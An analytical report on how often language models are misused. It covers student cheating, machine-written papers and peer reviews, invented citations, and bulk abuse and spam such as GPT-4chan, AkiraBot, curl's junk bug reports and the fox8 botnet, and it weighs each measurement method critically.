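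Even obvious signs that a student used a language model do not prove cheating. In summer 2026 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, cleared a student of fraud although the thesis contained false material generated by a model. Two other students lost their cases, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026).

Students also misunderstand the rules. Steven Buckley, who chairs misconduct cases for a school at City St George's, University of London, estimates that a few years ago about 60% of the students who came before a panel had not realised that using ChatGPT or Grammarly was an offence, and that the share is now perhaps 30% (*Several North East Universities had less AI academic misconduct cases in 2024/25*, Spark, 2026). Asking students in a survey whether they cheated will miss such people, and asking instead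 whether they used AI will include students whose lecturers told them to use it.

### What students admit

The longest British survey series comes from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. The latest edition, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), reports the answers of 1,054 full-time undergraduates.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
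|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Structuring their thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text and editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including machine-written text directly | 12% | 15% |

The last row comes closest to what most people mean by AI cheating. The share who had done it rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, and by 2026 it was four times the 2024 figure. A different organisation carried out the 2024 poll, so the rise from 2024 to 2025 is less certain than the rise from 2025 to 2026.

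The survey asks what students have "ever done", so the 12% is not a yearly rate and includes third-year students who pasted in a paragraph once in their first year. Some of the 12% may have had permission. Stephenson and Armstrong note that universities encourage or require many students to use AI in assessments, and the share of students who consider direct inclusion acceptable rose from 6% to 15% in a year. But some of the 25% who edited the text first will have broken their course's rules, so the true share of students who cheated could be above or below 12%.

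Small differences in wording can greatly change the reported rate of cheating. The Boar's *Universities struggle to detect flagrant AI usage amongst students, leaving few punished* (2025) reported that almost a fifth of students admitted copying directly from chatbots. HEPI's 2026 report gives 8% for students who included generated text directly in 2025 and 18% for those who first edited it with a digital tool. The Boar's figure seems to match the 18% who edited the text.

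The largest American study, a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities, asked about cheating itself. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published the results in *Science* in May 2026. About two thirds of the students used AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it, Kapoor reports in an interview with Chirikov for the university. That is about 6% of all the students.

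The researchers used an indirect method to make it easier for students to answer honestly. A common one is the list experiment. Half the students see a list of four harmless activities and say how many they have done, but not which. The other half do the same with cheating added to the list, so they never have to say directly that they cheated. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.09, about 9% of students have cheated.

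Indirect questions still miss students who broke a rule without knowing it, which is one reason Chirikov calls the estimate conservative. The estimate is also old, and Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey already felt like something "from a past life". Times Higher Education (2026) points out that models that reason through problems appeared in September 2024, after the survey, and made many supposedly AI-proof assignments vulnerable.

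Among students who used AI daily, 26% had cheated with it, compared with 7% of monthly users. Frequent use may lead to cheating, in which case the rate has probably risen as daily use has become more common. Alternatively, students inclined to cheat may use AI more. Chirikov says the data cannot separate the two explanations.

### What universities prove

In 2025 *The Guardian* asked 155 British universities for their records under the Freedom of Information Act, and 131 replied. Those universities had confirmed nearly 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). *The Boar* cites a lower figure from *The Times* for the Russell Group of 24 research universities, where fewer than 1 in 400 students received a penalty for misusing AI.

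No equally broad count exists for later years, but Spark, a student media outlet in Sunderland, obtained records from four universities in north-east England.

| University | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northumbria | 101 | 293 | 171 |
| Newcastle | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Sunderland | 5 | 52 | 65 |
| Durham | 0 | Fewer than 5 | 0 |

Excluding Durham, the total fell by 31% in the last year, from 356 to 245. But cheating itself may not have fallen. Colin Cooper, a consultant who works with universities on AI, told Spark that students had become better at hiding it, for instance by editing drafts heavily.

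The differences between universities are more informative than the trend. Northumbria and Newcastle are in the same city and both have tens of thousands of students, yet in 2023–24 Northumbria proved 27 times as many cases as Newcastle. A difference in how much their students cheat is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The universities must differ in how they look for cheating, what they count as a case, or whether they settle cases informally.

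Records elsewhere have the same problem. The Irish Examiner's *416 cases of students suspected of using AI to cheat* reports at least 416 suspected cases at Irish universities. Galway, one of the few to count AI cases separately, reported 298 of them. Oxford's central authorities handled 33 suspected cases between July 2023 and January 2026, 28 of them in 2025, according to Cherwell (2026). The University of East Anglia has figures but would not compile them for a freedom of information request, according to its response, *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct*.

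A change in reporting rules can also look like a rise in cheating. Cambridge upheld between 4 and 19 cases of academic misconduct of all kinds a year from 2019 to 2023, then 33 in 2024. Between the 2023 and 2024 counts, it began requiring departments to report cases they resolved themselves, according to Varsity's *University creates ‘AI’ category for academic misconduct after rise in cases*.

Cheating with a language model is hard to prove because there is no original text to compare the essay with. *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), Wonkhe's review of misconduct procedures at all 140 British universities, found that universities increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions. Counts based on admissions vary with students' willingness to confess.

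### What Turnitin's detector flags

*US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (Turnitin, 2026) reports the share of submissions, not students, in which Turnitin's software rated more than 80% of the text as machine-written. From October 2025 to April 2026, that share was 19.4% at American universities, 9.8% at British ones and 10.2% at Australian ones. In secondary schools it was 5% to 6%. The university figures cover 33 million American, 2.1 million British and 3.1 million Australian submissions, so sampling error is negligible.

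The detector's own errors matter more. If it catches 80% of such papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the true share would be about 11% in Britain and 23% in the United States. If it wrongly flags 4% instead, the shares would be about 8% and 20%. Errors of this size therefore do not explain why the American figure is twice the British one. The gap might come from differences in what lecturers allow or in which assignments pass through the software.

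Turnitin's figures also suggest rapid growth. In the detector's first three months in 2023, 3.3% of 65 million papers were at least 80% machine-written, according to Times Higher Education's *Turnitin says one in 10 university essays are partly AI-written* (2023). Turnitin (2026) announced that the share has been about 15% of essays since October 2025. The company used a newer version of the detector for the second figure, so some of the increase may come from better detection. But for better detection to explain the whole increase, the old version would have had to miss about four fifths of the papers that the new one flags, so most of the rise is probably real.

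Turnitin's figures estimate how much student work is mostly machine-written. They do not separate assignments that allowed AI from those that banned it, so even if every score is correct, how much of that work was cheating is unknown.

### The Reading test

Surveys and detectors cannot measure how often examiners overlook machine-written work. Researchers at the University of Reading tested this in summer 2023 by submitting answers written by GPT-4 to their own university's exams (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). The university created accounts for 33 invented students, which the researchers used to hand in 63 machine-written submissions in five undergraduate psychology modules, alongside 1,134 real ones.

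Students took all the exams at home, with either two and a half hours to write four short answers or eight hours to write a 1,500-word essay. The researchers pasted each question into a standard request that also asked for references to academic literature. They did not choose between outputs, and their only edits were to remove reference lists and add minimal formatting to essays, so they probably took less care than a real cheat would.

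The markers did not know about the test. They had received guidance on signs of misconduct, such as answers that seemed too good to be true, and most were aware that students might use ChatGPT. The exam system had no AI detector, but some markers checked suspicious answers with an online one.

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 submissions, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. All four were short answers rather than essays. With so few submissions, the underlying flagging rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

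The machine-written work also scored higher than the students' work, by an average of about half a degree class, or five percentage points. Only 16% of real submissions beat the typical machine-written one in the same module. Scarfe and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of student submissions, each the same size as the machine-written group, and the machine-written group had the higher median mark 83.4% of the time. This happened nearly always in four modules, but only 19% of the time in the one final-year module. The final-year result rests on three essays, so it is weak evidence that advanced work was safe even then.

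Some of the real students may have used ChatGPT too. If they did, and it raised their marks, the test understates the AI's lead over students who worked alone. The researchers could not estimate how many did, but they thought AI use must be widespread and cited the University of Glasgow's log of more than 150,000 connections to ChatGPT in about four months. Some of those connections, however, may have come from students asking for explanations or lecturers testing exam questions.

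The Reading test showed how badly one exam system detected machine-written answers in 2023, but it did not measure how much students cheat. Markers may have become more suspicious since, but models have also become much better writers. The admissions officers in a more recent test by Isley and colleagues did better than Reading's markers, but they knew they were looking for machine-written essays. Reading's markers had hundreds of scripts to grade and no particular reason to suspect any one of them.

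### Why the rates differ so much

| Instrument | What it counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| HEPI survey | Students who have ever put machine-written text directly into assessed work | 12% (December 2025) |
| Chirikov's survey | AI users who admit cheating with it | At least 9% (spring 2024) |
| University records | Confirmed cases in a year, relative to students | 0.5% (2023–24) |
| Turnitin | University submissions rated over 80% machine-written | 9.8% in Britain, 19.4% in the US (2025–26) |
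| Reading test | Machine-written submissions that markers flagged | 6% (2023) |

It is tempting to combine the last two kinds of British evidence. If universities catch 6% of cheats and prove 5.1 cases per 1,000 students, then about 8% of students cheat, which is close to what they told HEPI. But the agreement depends on how often each of them cheats. If a student hands in *n* machine-written pieces in a year and markers catch each with probability *c*, the chance of at least one catch is

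1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

If *c* is 6%, a student who cheats once has a 6% chance of being caught, and one who cheats eight times has a 39% chance. If every student who cheats did so eight times, 5.1 cases per 1,000 students would mean that only 1.3% cheat. The estimate would rise again if universities fail to prove many of the cases that markers flag. Nobody has measured how often students who cheat typically do so, so proven cases put only a very loose limit on how many students cheat.

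The share of submissions that are mostly machine-written also doesn't determine the share of students who hand them in. If a tenth of submissions are mostly machine-written, a tenth of students may be handing in only such work, or nearly all students may be handing it in occasionally.

### Has cheating grown, or changed its method?

Long-standing research found that more than 80% of high school students cheated in some way before ChatGPT, according to Victor Lee, Denise Pope and Sarah Miles in Kappan, an education magazine. The best evidence on what has changed since comes from surveys by researchers at Stanford University and Challenge Success, an affiliated non-profit. The researchers ask about particular acts and avoid the word "cheating", so students can report what they did without having to label it.

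*Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared anonymous answers from the same three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. Self-reported cheating stayed relatively stable. In a wider set of schools, the share of students who had paraphrased or copied a few sentences without credit in the past month ranged by school type from 21% to 30% in 2019 and from 25% to 31% in 2023.

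An early finding of no change was unsurprising, because many students had barely begun to use chatbots in 2023. But *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 4,354 students at six schools a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, again found no change in the pattern of cheating. Later surveys suggest a change in how students cheat. *When AI Replaces the Friend Who “Helped” With Chemistry Homework* (2026), by Challenge Success, reports that between winter 2024 and autumn 2025 students became less likely to work together when told to work alone and slightly less likely to copy homework, while unauthorised use of AI rose slightly. The last survey had 6,499 respondents.

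Challenge Success suggests that students may now be getting help from AI that they used to get from friends. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody followed individual students to see whether those who started using AI stopped copying. Some of the changes could also be due to differences in which schools took part.

The older survey questions may miss some cheating with AI, because a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not think of it as copying "from another source". The question about AI was added only in winter 2024. Lee and colleagues report that about one student in ten admitted having AI complete a whole paper in 2023–24 and 2024–25. They believe a similar number used to hand in bought or borrowed papers. If so, AI has mostly changed where such papers come from.

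Turnitin's data fit that account poorly. In the three years before ChatGPT, 6.86% of submissions had more than 80% of their text matching existing texts, mostly other students' papers. Since April 2023 the share has been 6.16%, according to Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range*. Wholesale copying fell by less than one percentage point, while the share of mostly machine-written work rose by about twelve points. If AI had mainly replaced copying, copying should have fallen much more.

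Two explanations could reconcile the findings. AI may have replaced essays bought from ghostwriters, which plagiarism checkers miss because the text is original. Or much of the growth in machine-written work may be at universities, whereas the Stanford surveys cover high schools, where Turnitin's figures for machine writing are lower. The evidence that AI has not increased cheating is fairly good for American high schools up to 2025, but there is no comparable series for universities.

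Other surveys are less alarming than they seem. Nearly 60% of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that students at their school cheat with chatbots "very often" or "somewhat often", according to *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026). That figure measures what teenagers believe about other students. If 100 students in a school of 1,000 handed in machine-written papers, all 1,000 could truthfully say that it happens often. In the same survey, 10% said they used chatbots for most or all of their schoolwork. *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating* (Sarat, 2026) gives a figure for cheating of every kind and notes that the problem existed long before ChatGPT.

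Marks could provide evidence of cheating that does not depend on students' honesty. At Brown University, the average on one test in 2026 was 96, and 40 students had perfect scores. Stauffer (2026), in *College Professor's Clever AI Trap Uncovers Rampant Cheating*, on a conservative website, writes that midterm averages in earlier years had been between 65 and 80. A jump that large is suspicious, but an easier test could also explain it, and a single course can't show how common cheating is. Chirikov told Kapoor that a recent paper of his found a broader effect, that students' use of AI on assignments can inflate marks across a whole course relative to what the students know. Such inflation would include the effect of permitted use, because AI raises marks whether or not the rules allow it.

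A better test would compare the same students' marks on coursework and in supervised exams, before and after ChatGPT. If coursework marks rose while exam marks stayed flat, students would be getting help they couldn't use in exams. But universities have been changing their assessments, which makes such comparisons harder. In the HEPI survey, 65% of students agreed that AI had changed their assessments a lot.

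### False accusations

Even a detector that is rarely wrong can flag many honest students' papers. If it wrongly flagged one human-written paper in a thousand, that would be roughly 27,000 papers among the 33 million American submissions in Turnitin's count. Nobody publishes the number of students whom universities wrongly punish, and it can't be calculated from a detector's error rate alone, because it also depends on how many flagged students universities investigate and how often those investigations clear them.

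The clearest documented cases come from the OIA, which published summaries of six complaints involving AI in July 2025. *Catching the wrong students*, a post by Aformeziem on HEPI's blog, describes several of them. A student with autism was penalized after software flagged an essay that the university later accepted as the student's own. The software had already wrongly flagged an earlier essay by the same student. Another student, a non-native speaker of English, said in a viva that they had looked up synonyms on Google, and the panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI.

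In a third OIA case, Turnitin flagged the coursework of an international student, who said they had used Grammarly and thought the rules allowed it. The university held a viva, which the student said came too long after submission, and then gave the work zero. The ombudsman upheld the complaint. Aformeziem adds that the student had not seen the evidence before the viva.

An upheld complaint shows that the university treated the student unfairly, not that the student was innocent. The OIA judges procedures, and its *Casework note* states that the burden of proving misconduct is on the university. It recommends looking at notes and earlier drafts, and weighing detection scores against other evidence. The OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, but this is weak evidence that false accusations are rare, because students who received only a warning have little reason to complain.

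Many more students fear being accused than complain about an accusation. In the HEPI survey, 42% of students said that the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. These figures include both innocent students and those who worry about being caught. In written comments, one student described worrying constantly about being flagged despite never having used AI for an assignment, and another described avoiding certain words. Lee, Pope and Miles heard of students who, after a false accusation, began using AI to alter their work to avoid another.

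Several universities have stopped using AI detectors. According to Aformeziem, the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses did so in 2024, Canada's Waterloo in September 2025 and Australia's Curtin in January 2026. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) describes a wider move away from them in the United States.

Aformeziem wants British universities to stop using AI detection as their main evidence of cheating, and relies heavily on the 2023 Stanford study of detector bias against non-native writers. That study's results are out of date for the best current detectors. The stronger argument is that, even if a detector is unbiased, a student cannot check its score or rebut it with a source, and a university that sees only the finished essay has little other evidence.

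### Machine-assisted research papers

Machine writing is more common among researchers than among students, but much less of it is misconduct. Using the word counts described earlier, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the machine-written share of biomedical abstracts at 31% for 2024.

Most of this is likely to be editing help. A researcher who asks a model to improve the English in a report of a real experiment has not misled anyone about the results. Major publishers generally allow this, although many require authors to disclose it. An author who doesn't disclose it breaks a rule, as did the student who left AI off the dissertation form, but that doesn't make the findings less reliable. Word counts cannot distinguish these papers from ones in which a model also invented the data.

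### Machine-written peer reviews

Peer review differs because editors ask reviewers for their own judgement. In the study of adjectives described earlier, Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted shortly before the deadline.

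The figure for a more recent conference is larger. Pangram ran its detector on about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and classed 21% as fully machine-written, according to a *Nature* report, *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (Naddaf, 2025). More than half the reviews showed some sign of AI use. Pangram classed only 1% of the 19,490 papers as fully machine-written.

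False positives are unlikely to account for much of the 21%, since Pangram flagged none of the older computer-science papers that Elazar and Antoniak gave it. But "fully machine-written" describes only the wording, and a reviewer might have read the paper closely, written rough notes and had a model turn them into paragraphs. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged most human abstracts after a model had improved them, so some of the almost 16,000 flagged reviews may contain the reviewer's own judgement, reworded by a model.

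ICLR allowed reviewers to polish their text with AI if they disclosed it. Reviewers who uploaded a paper and submitted the model's verdict as their own broke the rules, and may also have breached confidentiality by sharing an unpublished manuscript. The 21% includes an unknown mixture of permitted and prohibited use.

### Invented citations and formulaic papers

Invented citations are better evidence of carelessness than any detector score, because anyone can look up a reference. A language model that lacks the right source can still produce a plausible title, journal and list of authors. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding such references, checked 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading AI conference. It reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the papers, or about 1% of those it checked.

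An invented reference shows that the authors cited a work they cannot have read, which is at least negligent and can be misconduct, but it does not prove that the research is false. People also garble references by hand. In one OIA case, a postgraduate accused of using AI blamed faulty note-taking, and provided the correct sources and earlier drafts. Faulty note-taking can easily explain a wrong page number, but much less easily an article that does not exist.

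Neither a detector nor a reference check would reveal the problem of formulaic papers. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that use NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health, to link a single factor to a single disease. An average of 4 such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 before mid-October.

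With hundreds of variables to choose from, a researcher can produce a new paper by changing the factor or the disease and repeating the analysis. Many of the results will be false. If someone tests 1,000 pairs of variables that have no real connection, about 50 will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. A language model can write both the analysis code and the text, so producing these papers takes little effort.

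The growth is consistent with the spread of language models, but Suchak and colleagues did not establish which papers a model had written. Easier access to the data, pressure to publish and companies that sell ready-made papers could also have contributed. Writing to a formula is poor science but not necessarily misconduct. It becomes misconduct when authors hide failed analyses or put their names to a paper they bought.

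## What is known about abusive posts and bulk comment spam?

"Toxic spam" can mean hateful or harassing posts published in bulk, or adverts and nuisance messages sent to places where somebody has to read them, such as contact forms, comment sections and the queues where programmers receive bug reports. Investigators have caught people using language models for both, and a few cases have unusually good counts. Machine-written posts are also common on some large platforms, but nobody seems to have measured what share of them is abusive.

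### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, further trained a freely available language model on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for racism, sexism and conspiracy theories. He used 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, according to Fortune (2022). Kilcher called the model GPT-4chan and had bots post its output on the same board, where many readers thought the bots were people.

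The Next Web reports that the bots left more than 15,000 posts in one day, over 10% of everything posted on the board. Kilcher then upgraded them and ran them for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. The board shows a flag for each post's apparent country, and users grew suspicious because a poster with a Seychelles flag was so active. Kilcher later said that "Seychelles" had become slang on the board.

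The 10% figure is a rare case in which the machine-written share is known, because the man behind the posts counted them himself. It is a minimum, since other people may have been running bots too. It shows that one person with a 2022 model could produce a tenth of a busy forum's posts, but not that hate groups were doing so. Nobody measured whether the bots made the forum more hateful, which would have been difficult because the model had learned to write like the forum's users.

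Hundreds of AI researchers and developers condemned the project, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. Their petition called it "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and noted that the board had links to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, mocked the idea of asking an ethics committee to approve such an experiment. Kilcher called it a prank. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but thought a letter condemning a single independent researcher went too far, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

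### A state-linked harassment effort

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a much larger effort. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used it to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" aimed at silencing critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to these reports, 300 people worked on such operations in one province, other provinces had similar teams, and the teams used thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics.

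OpenAI searched the internet for traces of what the reports described.

| Claim in the status reports | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | Voice of America had reported such posts in 2023, and an X account had posted an obituary that August |
| They provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about the replies | X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, for reasons OpenAI could not confirm |
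| They impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts resembling Hui's, all created on the same day |
| They used over 50 accounts against a pro-Taiwan X user, and sent the user terrorist images | Nothing it could match to the claim, and the user's account was still active |

The posts reached few people. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. That would be a clear failure for propaganda, but harassment, such as a threatening private message, can work even if only the target reads it. The status reports claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify this, and officials have a reason to exaggerate their success to superiors. However, OpenAI warned against taking the claims lightly, given the physical and psychological harassment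 the user described.

The role of language models is much less certain than the harassment itself. The posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The user mainly used ChatGPT for paperwork, as did the Russian operation Dark Clark. Filing false complaints and running fake accounts also depends more on staff than on good writing.

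### AkiraBot and its logs

Spammers who advertise through website forms seldom leave records that outsiders can read, but the security company SentinelOne found several archives of code, with logs, for a tool called AkiraBot. It analysed them in *AkiraBot* (2025). The tool sends messages through the contact forms and live-chat windows of small businesses' websites, offering to improve their ranking in search engines. The advertised service costs about $30 a month and is a scam, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

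AkiraBot copies text from the target's website and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a template and an instruction to write a marketing message. The message briefly describes the business, so it looks as if somebody had visited the site. The tool delivers it by imitating an ordinary browser, paying outside services to solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles meant to keep bots out), and routing its traffic through many internet addresses.

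The logs from January 2025 list more than 80,000 websites that the tool spammed successfully and about 11,000 where it failed, a success rate of 88%. But there are more than 420,000 targets in the logs across all the archives, and if every target without a recorded success was a failure, the rate would be 19%. The count of at least 80,000 websites is therefore much more reliable than any success rate.

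A success here means the website accepted the message. The logs do not show how many owners read it or paid for the service, or how much the language model helped. SentinelOne thinks the varied wording probably got messages past spam filters, which is as plausible here as for reworded spam emails. But the tool would have needed its methods for getting past CAPTCHAs whatever the messages contained. Someone was already posting spam from the same template in 2023, so SentinelOne could have isolated the model's effect by comparing the newer messages with the older ones, but it did not. OpenAI disabled the key the tool used to access its model.

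### Machine-written bug reports

Software projects depend on strangers to tell them about security flaws. One such project is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. For years the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real security flaw. Language models made it easy to submit a long, convincing report of a flaw that did not exist, which a maintainer then had to spend time disproving.

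Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, has published figures on these reports since the problem began. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), he estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were machine-written junk and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. He also saw more worthless reports that he could not immediately attribute to AI, so 20% is probably an undercount.

The curl project first tried less drastic remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped, but not enough. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

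The junk reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the wave of AI reports. By October he had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

Several things could explain the change. Ending the bounty removed the reward for speculative reports, AI tools were improving quickly, and curl briefly moved its reports to another website before returning in March. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which suggests that better tools account for much of the change, though Stenberg called this poll unscientific.

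Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work. In mid-2025 curl received about two reports a week, of which 5% were genuine, or one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By late May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. If 15% were still genuine, that meant about one real vulnerability a week, plus six other reports that someone had to check. Many of those described real but harmless bugs. In October curl received about ten reports a day for a time, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October. The maintainers then decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public, so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, called this part of a "survival strategy".

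Most of these newer reports are honest and useful, so they are not misuse. The case shows that a large volume of machine-written text can overwhelm its readers even when the text is accurate. It also shows how quickly figures on machine-written abuse go out of date, since the 20% from July 2025 no longer describes curl's situation.

### What leftover phrases can find

Fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts, combined commercial spam with abusive comments. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found it by searching for the phrase "as an ai language model", which was common in ChatGPT's refusals. The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

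In a random sample of 100 of these 9,112 accounts, the researchers judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. They noticed that some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which were made to look like news outlets and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. All 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites seemed to belong to one network, fox8. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies, and followed and replied to one another. If the sample was typical, roughly 2,200 of the 9,112 accounts were bots, and fox8 may have been only about half of them.

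A refusal appears in a tweet only if the operator asks for something the model won't write or can't do, and then posts the answer unread. Tweets found this way therefore give a distorted picture of what the bots were for. Of the 1,205 tweets that exposed the accounts, 81% were refusals to write harmful content, but most of the network's other tweets may have been harmless, because a cheerful advert written as requested contains no refusal. A careful operator can also delete refusals with a simple keyword filter or use a model that never refuses. Yang and Menczer therefore called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg".

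The researchers also tried to find bots without relying on carelessness. They took OpenAI's detector, since withdrawn, and set a threshold that separated fox8 from human accounts fairly well. When they applied it to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815, or 41%. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors, and even "thank you" and "amen" got fairly high scores.

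### How many posts are machine-written?

Better detectors have since produced estimates for whole platforms. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) examined about 2.4 million posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share its detector attributed to AI rose from 1.8% to 37% on the blogging site Medium and from 2.1% to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3% to 2.5% on the discussion site Reddit. The starting figures predate ChatGPT and are presumably almost all false positives. Subtracting them barely changes the Medium and Quora results but halves the Reddit result to about 1.2%.

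La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, also found little machine-written text on Reddit between 2022 and 2024. They analysed nine million comments from 51 large communities and counted as machine-written only those their detector flagged with very high confidence. The highest monthly share in any community was 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers in February 2023. The share never exceeded 1.3% in the politics forum, and forums on suicide and mental health had very little.

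The most recent estimate comes from Pangram, which in April 2026 launched a browser extension that checks posts as people scroll past them. Users who agreed to share their data supplied 1,002,627 posts, according to PPC Land. The Decoder published the proportions of posts that Pangram classed as fully machine-written between April and June.

| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts of over 250 words |
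|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Pangram puts its false-positive rate at one in 10,000. Even if the rate were one in 100, the figures for LinkedIn would barely change, though Reddit's 3% would fall to about 2%. Selection bias matters more, because the users chose to install a detector. Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the figures are probably a lower bound, since such people are likely to avoid machine-written posts. But people whose feeds are full of these posts also have more reason to install a detector, so the figures could be too low or too high.

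These figures measure machine writing, not abuse, although 404 Media's headline was *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. LinkedIn itself offered members an AI writing tool for years, so many of the flagged posts may be ordinary announcements.

The estimates also leave out short posts, where harassment is most likely to occur because insults and threats rarely reach 50 words. Pangram ignored anything under 50 words, and La Cava and colleagues ignored comments shorter than 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which removed about three quarters of their collection.

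### What platforms would need to publish

No large social network appears to publish a transparency report that separates machine-written abuse from other abuse. Like the totals for fake reviews, the reports generally group removals by the rule a post broke, such as a rule against spam or harassment.

A platform could fill the gap by running the same detector, calibrated on short posts, on a random sample of the posts it removes for harassment and a random sample of all posts. If 10% of the removed posts and 9% of all posts turned out to be machine-written, harassers would be using models about as much as everyone else. If the figures were 40% and 9%, models would be much more common in abuse, though this would not show that they had increased the total amount of abuse.

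Detecting networks like fox8 would require account data, as detecting covert propaganda does. To measure harm, the platform would have to count the messages each target received and check whether the target then posted less or left. OpenAI could not test several of the claims about Chinese harassment because only the platforms hold the evidence. Twitter ended outside researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that their study might become impossible to repeat.

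## Why does observed abuse differ from demonstrated capability?

Language models can personalise phishing emails for three cents each and out-argue champion debaters. Yet phishing causes about the same share of data breaches as it did a few years ago, and most of the propaganda that OpenAI has traced to its models went unread. But students and spammers adopted machine writing within two or three years.

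Researchers and companies have offered five explanations for the gap: writing was never what limited abuse, defences mostly don't depend on wording, much abuse goes unnoticed, criminals have not yet caught up with what the models can do, and AI companies' safeguards restrain some of them. Several could be true at once, and they fit some abuses much better than others.

### Writing was never the scarce input

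Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who later reviewed AI use in the 2024 elections, made this argument about disinformation in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A propagandist has to produce a false story and get it into people's feeds, and a model makes only the first step cheaper. Their example is an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well. The fake spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it.

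Two Microsoft researchers, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, reached a similar conclusion about online crime in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They asked why most internet users seem to escape harm each year when so many attacks are possible, and argued that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average, not just in a lucky case. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

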